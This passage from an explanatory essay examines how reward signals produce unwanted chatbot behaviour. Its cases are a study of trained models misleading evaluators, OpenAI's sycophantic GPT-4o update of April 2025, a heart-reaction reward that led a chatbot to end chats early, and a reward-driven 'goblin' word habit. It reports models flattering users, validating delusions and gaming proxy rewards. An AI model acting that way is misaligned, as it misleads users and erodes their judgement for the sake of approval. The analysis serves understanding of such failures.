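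Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full stories, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

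They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the other reward model, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the code had truncated about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the missing information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time to check long sources. The human measurements still show that those trained models misled people. But this was largely because the reward couldn't reflect whether an answer was true, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how much ordinary reward modelling would mislead people.

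### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede every conversation) to reduce the problem, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

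OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. It explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say what that signal was.

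A small change in reward weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, this change moves the optimal policy from favouring the candid answer by 7.4 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by the same ratio. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

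The checks before release gave little warning. OpenAI's offline tests of skills, personality and general usefulness looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, so the test shared a weakness with the new reward signal. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery improves both the training score and the test result.

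Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to base its training more on long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

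Outsiders could confirm the behaviour but not the explanation given for it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of uncritical praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. In Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler points out that the behaviour contradicted the company's published specification. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the system prompts from before and after the rollback. Even if the prompts were genuine, they wouldn't show how OpenAI had trained the model. Nobody outside the company can inspect the reward signals, their weights or the A/B test results.

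OpenAI's explanation is a tentative, early assessment that each change "may have played a part". It is also unclear how new the thumbs data were, because the first account presents such ratings as a normal part of training and the second presents them as an additional signal in this update. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but it had no test for sycophancy, so one of them could have increased it unnoticed.

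If OpenAI is right, the main errors were systematic bias in the ratings and a poor choice of signal. Careless clicks would cancel out over many users, so they can't explain a consistent shift towards flattery. Neither account mentions a second training run with a different seed, so we can't tell how much training randomness contributed.

### Hearts and goblins

The clearest case of a badly chosen signal is the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes adding a reward model that predicted these reactions to the training of a deployed chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned users to a baseline model, a model with a moderate weight on hearts or one with a high weight, and each model answered at least a million prompts. Users gave more hearts to the models that put more weight on them, but the high-weight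 model also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

Here the proxy correctly predicted which way users' reactions would move, but hearts aren't what users come for. People may well send a heart in reply to a friendly goodbye, and a policy that says goodbye early collects it sooner. Random assignment shows that the three models did differ in how many hearts they received, but that difference could still be due to chance in training, since the comparison involved only one model at each weight.

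OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Both words appeared mostly in metaphors, and they became even more frequent with GPT-5.4.

Much of this came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

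The habit also spread to answers this reward had never applied to. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's outputs as examples to imitate. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

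This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for the GPT-4o update, because it compares answers to the same task and identifies a particular reward that favoured the habit. It doesn't prove that the reward model favoured the word itself, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers would have tested this. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which also explains part of why the word was concentrated in Nerdy answers.

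OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality, so the drop doesn't show what effect the reward had. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after the fix.

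The goblins look like a systematic error in a reward for style. OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from human labels or an AI judge, so the error may not have come from annotators. The problem is repetition, as with the stories that nearly all began with the same line. A single goblin can be charming, and users complain only when goblins keep appearing.

### Why one cause is hard to isolate

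Companies change many things between versions of a chatbot. OpenAI names three in the GPT-4o update (user feedback, memory and newer data) and says there were others. Testing every combination of just those three would take eight training runs, or 40 with five random seeds for each. A company that wants to fix a product quickly has little reason to pay for these runs when it can restore the old version or undo several suspected changes at once.

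The possible causes also reinforce each other. Raters may slightly favour agreement, a reward model may exaggerate that preference, and a new weight may let the policy act on it. Removing any one of these might stop the behaviour, so a successful fix doesn't show that the others were harmless. In the goblin case, a reward, a prompt and reused training examples all encouraged the same behaviour.

Public cases are also unrepresentative. Users and staff noticed the flattery and the goblins because they were annoying or bizarre. Users may not complain about an error they enjoy, and an error caused by one unlucky training run may disappear with the next model before anyone investigates.

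### Approval now and approval later

A rating records what a user thinks of an answer shortly after reading it, often before they can know whether the advice was good. The nervous speaker might give a page of reassurance a thumbs-up the night before the presentation, then wish the next day that the assistant had told them to practise. The user may also be forming a preference on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue about annotators.

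*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) finds that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became less inclined to act in ways that would help others, but they rated its answers as higher in quality and trusted it more.

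*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in thumbs ratings from ordinary use of Claude. Users rated conversations favourably, at least in the short term, when the assistant risked weakening their own judgement or control, and the pattern was similar across topics. The data cover only users who chose to leave a rating, and don't show whether anyone later regretted the conversation.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the right problem, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. The speaker's opinion a week later will depend on how the talk went, which the assistant's answer influenced only a little. Fewer people will reply to a survey sent later than press a feedback button right away. Counting how many users return would be easier, but it could reward the same flattery, because participants in the 2025 experiments were also more willing to use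 the sycophantic model again.
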